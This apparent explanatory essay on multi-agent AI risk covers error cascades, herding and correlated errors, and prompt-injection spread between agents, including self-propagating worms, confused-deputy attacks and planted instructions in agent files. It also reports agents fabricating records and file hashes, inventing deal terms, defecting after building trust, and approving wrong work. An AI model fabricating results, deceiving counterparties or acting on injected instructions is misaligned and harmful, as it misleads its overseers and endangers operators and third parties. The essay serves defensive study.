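# How untrustworthy AI agents can spread failures to other AI agents and the systems they run

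## What interacting AI agents are and how they can fail to be trustworthy

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that works in a loop, planning a step, acting through software tools, observing the result and planning again. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use that loop to distinguish an agent from a chatbot that answers once and stops. Their report, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's AI Safety Institute, uses words like "planning" and "negotiating" to describe what the software outputs, without claiming that anything like human intent lies behind it. References to an agent's "aims" should be read the same way.

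Companies and individuals now run AI agents in places where other people's agents also operate. Some of those other agents make errors, some follow instructions planted by an attacker, some pursue goals nobody gave them, and some correctly follow the instructions of a person who means harm. A fault in one agent can spread to others through the messages they exchange or through the files, markets and websites they all use. The damage can be far larger than the original fault, even when most of the agents behave well.

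### One purchase, two agents

Suppose a manufacturer deploys an agent to buy pumps. The manufacturer is the agent's operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys the agent and on whose behalf it acts. A supplier runs its own agent to quote prices and book deliveries, and this agent is the counterparty from the manufacturer's side. The two agents exchange messages, but they also affect each other through their shared environment, which consists of the things both read or change, such as the supplier's stock list or the prices on a public marketplace. A third agent that never contacts either of them can still prevent the sale by buying the last pumps.

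One side of this arrangement is already automated at scale. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, though as of August 2026 people still answered for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues regard agents on both sides as a near-term extension. Agents have also begun to build the shared environment. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents through MCP, a common connection standard. The share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A purchasing agent that picks a price-comparison tool from a public directory may well be running code that another agent wrote.

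The manufacturer can read its own agent's instructions and logs, but for the supplier's agent it has only the messages, the deliveries and whatever the supplier chooses to disclose.

### Faithful and harmless are different things

A faithful agent pursues what its operator intends, within the limits the operator set, whether or not those intentions are good. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak counts the technical problem of alignment as solved once AI systems follow both the words and the intent of their instructions and report accurately on what they do. He accepts that such systems could still carry out harmful instructions. A solution would also not guarantee that every AI system is faithful, and Barak worries that well-built systems will meet others that are less faithful or that obey bad actors.

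An agent can betray a good operator, or it can faithfully carry out a bad operator's orders. An agent that refuses a fraudster's orders is unfaithful to its operator but safer for everyone else. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 2026 revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization as separate values.

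### Four kinds of untrustworthy agent

An untrustworthy agent is one that others cannot safely rely on, whatever the reason. For example, the supplier's agent might write that it can deliver 500 pumps at $40 each on 3 March when no pumps will come. Such a message can have four quite different explanations.

The agent may be mistaken. It may have read the wrong line of the stock list, or guessed when it should have asked. Such errors are common even in easy tasks. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, describes a trial in which the payments company Visa sent 22 shopping agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 trips for each agent. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents never asked an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with video games. The shop would have had no way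 to notice, since an order for the wrong television looks like any other order. A confident tone doesn't show that the agent is right either, because language models often misstate how sure they are.

An agent can also be untrustworthy because someone has hijacked it. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in something the agent reads and the agent treats that text as an instruction. The hijacked agent keeps its valid credentials and clean record, which makes it dangerous to a counterparty that trusts both. The only outward signs may be an odd request or a strangely worded message. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that documented 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, though this figure doesn't show how many succeeded.

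An agent may also pursue aims that its operator never gave it. For example, an agent told to close deals may invent a delivery date to close one. Researchers have observed this sort of bad-faith bargaining in simulated trading. One version is especially awkward for a counterparty because the agent earns trust by dealing honestly for a long time, then defects when the stakes are highest. It is unclear how much of this happens in ordinary business. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, July 2025) judged that most risks to organisations then came from agents that were not capable enough, and only a minority from deception, but the models have improved a great deal since.

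In the remaining story, the agent works perfectly but the supplier is a fraud, so there is no malfunction to detect. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a set of sales data from a company that screens online orders for fraud, warns shops that fraud rings use the same tools as honest shoppers. In the week of 23 November 2026, 80% of the orders that agents placed with Forter's merchants went through the shops' ordinary web pages, up from 15% in early September. On those pages, an agent fills in the forms much as a person would. Forter has a product to sell, but the difficulty it describes is real, because a shop that blocks everything resembling a bot also turns away its customers' agents.

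A phone call to the supplier would distinguish some of these cases. A person at the supplier will be as alarmed as the buyer if the agent is mistaken, hijacked or acting on its own aims, while a fraudster will confirm the order. But phone calls are slower than messages between agents, and an agent that sees only the messages has little evidence for telling the cases apart. WOLF tests agents on a version of the party game Werewolf, in which players must find the hidden adversary among them. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly even among competent human players. The game only loosely resembles procurement, but Reid and colleagues also conclude that an agent dealing with strangers on the open internet cannot tell an honest misunderstanding from an attack. They advise treating every such stranger as a possible adversary.

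### Why safe agents need not form a safe group

Removing all four kinds of agent would not solve the problem. When developers call an agent safe, they are describing how it behaved under test conditions, and the presence of other agents changes those conditions.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers trained one copy on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull to the left. When the two drove in the same simulated traffic, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers chose conflicting rules on purpose, so the figure doesn't estimate how often drivers would fail on real roads. But the experiment shows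 that testing either model only with copies of itself could have found nothing wrong, because each had learned its rule correctly.

The other reason is that operators have differing interests, which better engineering does not remove. An agent aligned with its operator will act on that operator's side of a conflict. If two manufacturers both need the last 500 pumps, for example, their purchasing agents will compete for them even if each is perfectly faithful to its manufacturer.

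The idea is older than language-model agents. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that tightly coupled systems turn small faults into large accidents, and by 2006 the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul was writing about failures that emerge only when computer systems interact. In AI safety, the best-known statement is Andrew Critch's March 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch imagines a "production web" in which companies automate their management because those that do not fall behind. The companies then trade mostly with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to live, though no single company or machine is the cause. He varies which jobs are automated first and whether banks and regulators adapt, but the outcome is the same each time. Critch argues that a process driven by competition may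 not depend on which agents carry out which steps, so repairing one agent or company might not stop it. He thought it worthwhile both to improve agents and to weaken competitive pressure. The essay offers scenarios but no data. Before it appeared, Joel Leibo and colleagues had run experiments in 2017 on how AI agents behave when self-interest and the common good conflict, and David Manheim had classified ways that multi-agent systems can fail in 2019.

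### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by asking whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate, and how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same objective fail to cooperate. For example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent and warehouse agent might both detect that pumps are running low and both place the same order.

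Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. It covers any outcome that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else, including lawsuits, wars and overfished lakes. Suppose the manufacturer would pay up to $45 a pump and the supplier would accept as little as $38. Any price in between is better for both than no deal. If each agent overstates its position and the talks collapse, that is a conflict even though neither attacked the other.

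Collusion is unwanted cooperation, especially in markets. For example, two suppliers' agents, each told only to maximise profit, end up holding the price at $45.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect conflict and collusion to fade, because these arise from the agents' objectives, and more capable agents may make them worse. Faithful agents can produce all three failures. Mistaken and hijacked agents fit this scheme poorly because it classifies failures by what agents are trying to do. The report deals with incompetence and vulnerability separately, among seven risk factors that include private information, the shape of the network connecting the agents, and feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 announcement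 of the report, described most of these dynamics as not yet having emerged.

### Who makes the rules

How much anyone can do about an untrustworthy counterparty depends on what binds the two operators. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Setting | Who governs | What trust rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | Knowing where each agent came from | Help-desk agents inside one company |
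| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules | The agreement, or a platform that enforces it | Pricing agents on an online marketplace |
| Open environment | Nobody | Whatever an agent can verify for itself, or nothing | An agent buying from a stranger on the web |

A purchasing agent can move between settings in an afternoon. It works under federated governance when it buys from a regular supplier with a standing contract. If that supplier runs out of stock and the agent finds another through a web search, it is operating in an open setting, where the manufacturer holds fewer of the available controls. Companies can also misjudge which setting they are in. A firm that builds a customer-service agent for human customers may believe that it governs every agent in the system, but a customer may send their own agent to make a complaint.

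### How far deployment has come

Reid and colleagues found that in mid-2026 most firms had not deliberately connected their agents to one another. They spoke with only a selection of companies, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents, so their findings give a rough picture of the market. Firms mostly used agents for internal work that a person or a program could check, such as coding and research, and for narrow customer-facing tasks under strict limits. When several agents handled one query, they usually worked one at a time. Coding tools were an exception because they start several worker agents at once. Agents belonging to different employees could also interact by accident through a shared calendar or document.

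Industry surveys suggest wider use. In Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, 57% of organisations used agents for work with several stages and 16% for processes that ran across teams. A Salesforce survey of 1,050 IT leaders, as reported by Claw Times, found an average of 12 agents per company, half of them working in isolation. Digitalisation World's *Enterprise AI* cites the data company Databricks, whose customers' use of multi-agent systems grew by 327% in four months of 2025. Anthropic, Salesforce and Databricks all sell agent software, and the Databricks growth rate is reported without a starting level. Different definitions also explain part of the gap. A sales report counts a workflow in which one agent hands a form to the next as "multi-agent", while the Australian researchers were looking for agents that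 firms had intentionally connected across business functions.

Consumers have adopted agents faster than firms have, because they don't need a compliance department's approval. By August 2026 their agents had started using services that companies had built for people, and many more did so that autumn. The cybersecurity company Cheq recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic in the 45 days after the release of consumer agents such as Instinct and Meta's Muse, according to *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026). *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that traffic from shopping agents on the retail platform commercetools quadrupled in a month. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders in the week around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season.

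These multiples are large, but agents still placed only about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). If that ratio also held for Forter's merchants, another year of the same growth would bring it to roughly one in 31, though this calculation is not a forecast. Most of these agents dealt with a web page because the shop had no agent of its own. The rapid growth was therefore in the number of agents acting in a shared environment, while conversation between agents was still uncommon. The agents were also less varied than the number of shoppers using them would suggest. In the last full week of November, Muse alone placed 53% of the agent orders that Forter recorded, and Muse, Grok and ChatGPT together placed 90%.

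## How one agent's mistake passes through others uncorrected

In the pump purchase, suppose the supplier's agent makes an honest mistake. It reads the stock-list entry for a different pump, which shows 500 units, and offers to deliver on 3 March. The manufacturer's purchasing agent cannot see the list, so it checks the offer against its own instructions. It finds the price and date acceptable, places the order and tells the planning agent that the pumps are "secured for 3 March". The planning agent schedules assembly for 4 March, cancels a backup order with another supplier and enters "delivery confirmed" in the production schedule. A week later, a customer-service agent reads the schedule and promises finished machines to 30 customers.

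Every agent after the first acted reasonably on what it had read. But the claim became more certain at each step, from an offer to an order to a confirmed delivery to a promise, although nobody had learned anything new about the pumps. If the supplier's agent corrects itself the next day, the schedule and the 30 promises stay as they are until someone traces them back to its mistake. This is a cascade, a failure in which one agent's fault causes faults in others, which cause more in turn.

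Free text makes this kind of handoff easy to get wrong. The purchasing agent's note left out where the date came from and whether anyone had checked it, and the format required neither. Agents lose the same information when they condense their own work to save memory. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that an agent can often catch a discrepancy within a session by checking its action logs. But repeated summarising removes the supporting detail, so a later agent receives only the conclusion and treats it as fact. An agent that finds a gap in the record may also invent a plausible explanation and continue.

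An agent that receives a mistaken result could still check it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies failures among agents that each hold private information, lists several ways this fails. Sometimes no agent re-checks a result. Sometimes an agent files a result because another agent seems to corroborate it, though nobody has checked the corroboration. An agent can also detect a problem without anything changing. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in a fixed sequence to forecast a probability. The later agents gave a confident figure without verifying that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the fixed order gave them no chance to go back and look.

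How far an error travels depends partly on how easily the next agent can check it. Reid and colleagues point out that software is unusual because programs can verify the output automatically and errors surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person's judgement, and a long plan has no known correct answer to check it against, so early errors compound over every later step. The delivery date is hard to check in the same way as a long plan, since nobody at the manufacturer will see that it is wrong until the pumps fail to arrive.

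### The contact list that never existed

AI Village, a public experiment, produced this whole sequence, from an invented detail to a shared record. It gives AI agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat, and assigns them goals that can take weeks. In the spring of 2025 it had four agents (its main group had 27 by August 2026), and their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The organisers published their own account, *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*.

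One of the four, OpenAI's o3, was responsible for finding a venue and had already invented a budget and a phone. Then, for no reason the organisers could identify, it invented a mailing list of 93 people and told another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look the list up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. The shared files now contained something that matched o3's description.

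All four agents, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then spent about eight hours each, over four days, trying to recover the contacts. Several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed, but they kept searching. According to AI Digest's timeline *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A computer calculates these hashes from a file's contents, so a file that doesn't exist cannot have one. A language model wrote the timeline, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues. o3 later included some media outlets.

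One of the organisers also had to tell the agents that they had not lost any responses to their sign-up form. He thought one of them had "hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". The organisers' account explains the venue search similarly, saying that o3 invented more than the other agents, which tended to accept its claims without checking and save them. A correction in the group chat did not delete the entries in four separate memories, which may be why the human warnings had so little effect.

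True information did not always spread as well. Gemini emailed an image for the story to all the other agents, and none of them used it. The organisers could not explain why some items entered the agents' collective memory and others disappeared. The agents eventually accepted that the list had never existed, and 23 people came to the event on 18 June. The episode shows that an error can survive direct and repeated correction once several agents have stored it. It involved four models that are now old, and one episode can't establish how often this happens.

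### What small error rates do in a chain

A long chain of agents can fail often even when each agent rarely does. If ten agents work one after another and each is right 98% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98^10, or about 82%.

| Chain | Calculation | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, each right 98% of the time | 0.98¹⁰ | 82% |
| The same chain with one agent right only 80% of the time | 0.98⁹ × 0.80 | 67% |
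| The same weak agent, with a check that corrects half its errors | 0.98⁹ × 0.90 | 75% |
| Twenty agents, each right 98% of the time | 0.98²⁰ | 67% |

One weak agent does about as much harm here as ten extra steps. For the ten-agent chain to succeed 95% of the time, every agent would need to be right about 99.5% of the time.

The multiplication assumes that any single error ruins the result and that the agents' errors are independent, meaning that one agent's success doesn't change the odds for the next. If the agents tend to fail on the same difficult jobs, the chain succeeds more often than calculated. At the extreme, all ten agents fail on the same 2% of jobs, and the chain succeeds on the other 98%. A chain can also do worse than calculated, because an agent that is right 98% of the time in tests may be less reliable with the unusual inputs that other agents send it.

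The table also assumes, optimistically, that the check never damages a correct answer. A checker that sometimes does can improve a weak agent's accuracy but reduce a strong one's. Suppose an agent is right with probability *p*, and a checker repairs a share *r* of its errors but spoils a share *h* of its correct answers. Accuracy after the check is *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*r*. If the agent is right 80% of the time, a checker that repairs half the errors raises accuracy as long as it spoils fewer than 12.5% of the correct answers. If the agent is right 98% of the time, the same checker lowers accuracy if it spoils more than about 1% of them.

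*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured how often later agents in a three-agent chain fixed or introduced errors. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the problem with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. The chains answered 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and standardised exams, using eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Planners' error rates ranged from 0.8% (Gemini on programming) to 40.5% (GPT-4o on the exams). Depending on the model and role, the later agents corrected 1.3% to 10% of answers and changed 0.25% to 1.9% from right to wrong. These rates seem to count every answer an agent handled, including those already correct, so the correction rates would understate how often an agent fixed a wrong answer.

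On the logic questions, GPT-4o planners were wrong 28.6% of the time, and adding a GPT-4o executor and critic left that error rate unchanged. With Claude as the executor and Gemini as the critic, it fell to 19.4%. Copies of one model did sometimes correct each other, though. On the exam questions, GPT-4o planners were wrong about 40% of the time, but the all-GPT-4o chain ended with 23% of its answers wrong.

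As a safeguard, those chains passed work along in a structured format. In less structured chains, the last agent could undo good work. Gemini alone answered 99.2% of the programming questions correctly, but a chain that ran from Gemini to Claude to GPT-4o answered only 71.7%. The prompts may explain part of this loss, because Claude scored 54% on these questions when working alone but 96% as a planner in the structured chains. All the questions had known answers, so researchers could tell which agent was at fault, but a company whose agents disagree about a delivery date has no known answer to check against.

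The arrangement of the agents also matters. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied this in six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, models that are now several generations old. The researchers made one agent in each system faulty without telling the others. They either rewrote the agent's role so that it made subtle errors, or intercepted its messages and inserted errors, by default in 20% of the lines. The tasks were writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating sentences and judging the quality of texts, each scored from 0 to 100.

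One faulty agent lowered performance by an average of 23.7 points in linear teams, where messages pass in one direction. The drop was 10.5 points in flat teams, where agents talk as equals, and 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, where an agent at the top receives work from several others. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to the top agent seeing several attempts at the same task. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the faulty agent was the programmer in the linear teams but only one of several problem-solvers in the hierarchical ones. But a team with a single programmer has no second version to compare with, and the same is true of many real chains.

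The fault lowered performance by 22.6 points in code generation but only 4.7 in translation, where a slightly wrong word may leave the sentence usable. In some teams, the inserted errors improved the result, by as much as 12.1% in one setting. An obvious error may have prompted the other agents to look more carefully, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

Agent teams have also failed without anyone sabotaging them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of agent teams in seven popular software frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Depending on the framework, the teams failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. About 44% of the failures came from the design of the system, 32% from misalignment between agents (for example, an agent that ignores another's input) and 24% from poor checking of the work.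 Many of the checking agents made only superficial checks. One confirmed that a chess program compiled but did not test whether it followed the rules of chess.

These failure rates don't measure how much errors compound between agents, since a single agent would have failed some of the tasks too. Cemri and colleagues also found that teams of agents often did little better than single agents on popular benchmarks, so a company may take on the risks of a chain of agents for little benefit.

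Better models still make bad checks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to newer models and looked for the failures that best separated unsuccessful runs from successful ones. The largest gap was in incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong output. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Some of this gap is expected, because a run that ends with a wrong answer probably includes an agent approving one. More surprisingly, half of the successful GPT-OSS runs also contained a bad check, which either did not affect the outcome or was later reversed.

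### Why more reviewers may not help

The obvious response to unreliable agents is to ask several and take the majority answer. If five agents each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time, because at least three agents must err together.

Now suppose that in half of all cases the five agents share a single answer, as if one agent had voted five times. The group is wrong 20% of the time in those cases and about 6% of the time in the others, for an average of about 13%. Adding agents hardly helps. A group of nine is still wrong about 11% of the time, and no number of agents can bring the error rate below 10%, because the cases with a shared answer contribute that much on their own.

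Unanimity also loses most of its value as evidence. When five independent agents all agree, they are wrong about one time in 1,000. If they instead share an answer in half of all cases, a unanimous group is wrong about one time in seven. A manager who looks only at the votes cannot tell the two cases apart. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* compares this to sending three engineers to check a bridge. Their agreement is reassuring only if each of them checked the bridge independently.

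When agents in a chain make errors on the same jobs, fewer runs fail than if the same number of errors were spread across different jobs. But when agents vote, shared errors remove the disagreement that would have exposed the mistake.

Agents can reach the same wrong answer for two reasons, which Reid and colleagues treated as different failure modes in 2025. Agents built on the same or similar models can make the same mistake without communicating. Agents can also start with different answers and abandon the correct ones after seeing what others chose, which researchers call conformity. Asking each agent separately, before any discussion, helps to distinguish the two causes. If the answers are already wrong in the same way, the models are the likelier source, and keeping the agents apart will not help. If the answers differ and the error spreads only after the agents see one another's, the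 discussion is the cause.

#### The same mistake, made separately

A correlated failure occurs when several agents make the same mistake at once. Using different brands of model protects against this less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had guessed at random among three wrong options.

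Agents that run on the same model can behave very similarly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another trial, the researchers asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half built one of the same two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another. Anthropic expects less uniformity in real use, where agents have different instructions, histories and underlying models, but still more than among people facing the same situation.

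It is harmless in itself for agents to use the same name for a piece of code. But if the same habit leads five reviewing agents to misread the stock list in the same way, their five reviews protect the manufacturer no better than one would.

Shehata and Li (2026) report a related effect from 36 experiments with 12,804 recorded runs, on tests that included software repair and general assistance. In groups dominated by related models, adding more agents made wrong answers more stable without making correct answers more likely. They call this a law, but three benchmarks are limited evidence for one. The result agrees with the arithmetic above, in which extra votes cannot remove an error that all the voters share.

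#### Following the crowd

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) isolated conformity by comparing groups of agents that could see earlier choices with groups that could not. It adapted Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how popular each one was. The 2026 experiment used 168,480 agents on 13 models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw all 48 titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one.

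For each model, 1,440 agents did this without any information about the others, which showed how appealing the songs were to that model. The researchers then ran 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents each, in which every agent saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight worlds listed the titles in random order, and the other eight listed the most popular first. Every count started at zero, so any difference between worlds of the same kind had to come from chance and from the agents' influence on one another.

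For every model, the influenced groups' recommendations moved away from those made independently. The researchers measured this with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares each song's share of recommendations in the influenced world with its share in the independent one. It averages the logarithms of the ratios between these shares, giving more weight to songs popular in the influenced world, and is zero when the shares are identical. The average divergence was about nine times the human level when titles appeared in random order and about four times when popular titles came first.

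For all 13 models, when popular titles came first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. In the original human data, popularity moved closer to independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 worlds. The AI agents showed no such consistent movement, and the average change was close to zero when popular titles came first. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that a longer run might have produced some correction.

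The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to music while the agents read lyrics, and the layouts differed. No song is a correct answer, so the experiment measures a loss of independence but not, directly, of accuracy. Agents could recommend only songs they had chosen to read, a bottleneck that is common in real systems. A purchasing agent, for example, can compare only the suppliers it has chosen to look up. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, the herding weakened but did not disappear.

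More capable models herded less. GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence when popular titles came first, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Another experiment, which ScienceAlert reported on in August 2026, gives a different impression. Agents saw everyone else's choices and chose again, one at a time. Most models drifted towards the more popular option without being told to, and more capable models could hold a consensus among 1,000 agents or more. Both findings could be true if capable models rely on their own judgement when they have a basis for it and follow the crowd when they do not.

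Discussion can spread errors as well as correct them. *The Cost of Consensus*, by Bertalanič and Fortuna, found that debates among copies of a single model amplified errors. On hard tests, the group often did worse than one copy working alone. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* also reports a case from the forecasting study in which one agent gave up a correct minority view after the others criticised it.

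Anthropic tested whether a group could use a fact that only one member had. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held private facts that should have led the group to the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models tested. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the agents could do the reasoning. The groups failed because members either did not mention what they knew or did not press it once the others had agreed.

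Telling agents to be more sceptical of each other would not solve this, because in the group decisions it would have made the one agent with the decisive fact even easier to ignore. More scepticism would have helped in a separate Anthropic test, where an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes gave false reports. The agent received no warning, but it could discover the problem by comparing overlapping reports. As the false reports became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

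## How a hostile or hijacked agent takes over others

The mistaken delivery date spread because each agent believed what the previous one had written. An attacker can plant false beliefs and also direct what an agent does. Suppose the supplier's quote for the pumps includes an instruction for any AI agent reading it to forward the manufacturer's other quotes to an outside address. A human buyer would find this odd and ignore it, but the purchasing agent may follow it, using the manufacturer's own email account.

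### Why a message can act as a command

A language model reads the operator's instructions, the supplier's quote and the agent's own notes as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and nothing in that sequence enforces a difference between instructions and information. Developers train models to favour the operator's instructions, but the right wording can overcome this learned tendency. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug. In the agents studied, a text file named the owner, but the model could not verify that a message came from that person.

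An agent's job is to respond to what its counterparties write, so it can't protect itself by ignoring them. A quote of $38 a pump should change what the purchasing agent does. A notice that the supplier has changed its bank account could be a routine update or an attempted theft, and the two may be worded identically. When agents deal mainly with other agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out in *Lessons from Moltbook*. An attacker who controls what one agent writes can therefore reach every agent that reads it.

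### Three routes from one agent to another

The simplest route is prompt injection by a counterparty. Its effect often ends with the task, but it lasts longer if the injected text reaches something the agent will read again. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives agents memory, messaging accounts and control of a computer, lets an agent edit its own instruction files, including one that lists what it should check at regular intervals. According to Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, once an attacker has changed that list, the system treats the change as the agent's own intent. The agent then carries it out with tools its operator authorised.

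An injected instruction can also include a command to pass it on. The purchasing agent copies the text into its next report, the planning agent reads the report and copies the text into the production schedule, and so on, with no further action by the attacker. Computer worms have spread between machines in this way for decades, but they usually exploit a flaw in a program, while an injected instruction needs only agents that read and write.

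An agent with few permissions can also get a more powerful agent to act for it. Security researchers call the more powerful agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, the purchasing agent cannot pay invoices, but it can write to the finance agent. If a hostile quote leads it to ask the finance agent to change the supplier's bank details, the request looks routine, because the purchasing agent sends such requests every week. Both agents stay within their permissions, so a check on permissions alone would find nothing wrong. The manufacturer therefore cannot judge the risk from an agent only by what that agent can do itself.

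### When an attack keeps spreading

Whether an attack dies out or grows depends on how many further agents each affected agent affects. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number. If an affected agent contacts *k* others, and each contact succeeds with probability *p*, then

*R* = *k* × *p*

When *R* is below 1, each round of spread is smaller than the last. When *R* is above 1, each round tends to be larger, until most contacts are with agents the attack has already reached.

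Suppose that every agent contacts 10 others, and that an attack succeeds against 2% of careful agents and 30% of careless ones. If a share *c* of all agents is careless, then

*R* = 10 × [0.02 × (1 − *c*) + 0.30 × *c*] = 0.2 + 2.8*c*

This equals 1 when *c* is 0.8 ÷ 2.8, or about 29%.

| Share of careless agents | Reproduction number | What follows from one affected agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | About 1.25 agents affected on average, counting the first |
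| 20% | 0.76 | About 4 agents affected on average |
| 29% | 1.0 | The threshold |
| 40% | 1.32 | Self-sustaining spread is possible |
| 100% | 3.0 | Rapid spread is likely |

An attack can sustain itself even when most agents are careful. Reducing the careful agents' 2% to zero would only raise the threshold from 29% careless agents to 33%, while halving every agent's contacts to five would raise it to 64%. With 40% careless agents, the reproduction number is above 1, but about half of all outbreaks would still die out by chance, mostly in their first few steps.

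The calculation assumes that every agent is equally likely to contact any other, but real agents tend to deal with the same partners repeatedly. If only 10% of agents are careless but eight of each one's ten contacts are also careless, the reproduction number within that group is 8 × 0.30, or 2.4. The attack can persist there and keep reaching careful agents outside, even though the overall share of careless agents is far below 29%.

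Hubs, which are agents or platforms with unusually many contacts, have an even larger effect. Suppose agents still average 10 contacts, but 5% have 105 each and the other 95% have five. If contacts run in both directions, a hub is 21 times as likely as an ordinary agent to be at the other end of any given contact. An agent reached through a contact therefore has 57.5 contacts on average. Multiplying that by 2% gives a reproduction number of 1.15, so the attack could sustain itself even if every agent were careful.

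### The first laboratory worms

In 2024 three groups of researchers showed that self-spreading inputs could work. They used models that are now several generations old.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris-II, a worm that spread between email assistants. Each assistant automatically stored incoming messages, retrieved relevant ones when drafting a reply, and could copy the malicious text into that reply. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, a compromised assistant that writes to more than five new ones will compromise more than one of them on average, which is enough for the worm to keep spreading. The attack did not require the recipient to click on anything,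 but it did require the assistant to store and retrieve the message without being asked. The researchers tested the worm in a controlled setting, not on public email.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) simulated up to one million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images and text. In each round, the agents formed random pairs, and one agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked the other a question about it. The researchers altered one image so that agents would tend to choose it and then behave harmfully, and placed it in one agent's album. After 27 to 31 rounds, almost all the agents were affected.

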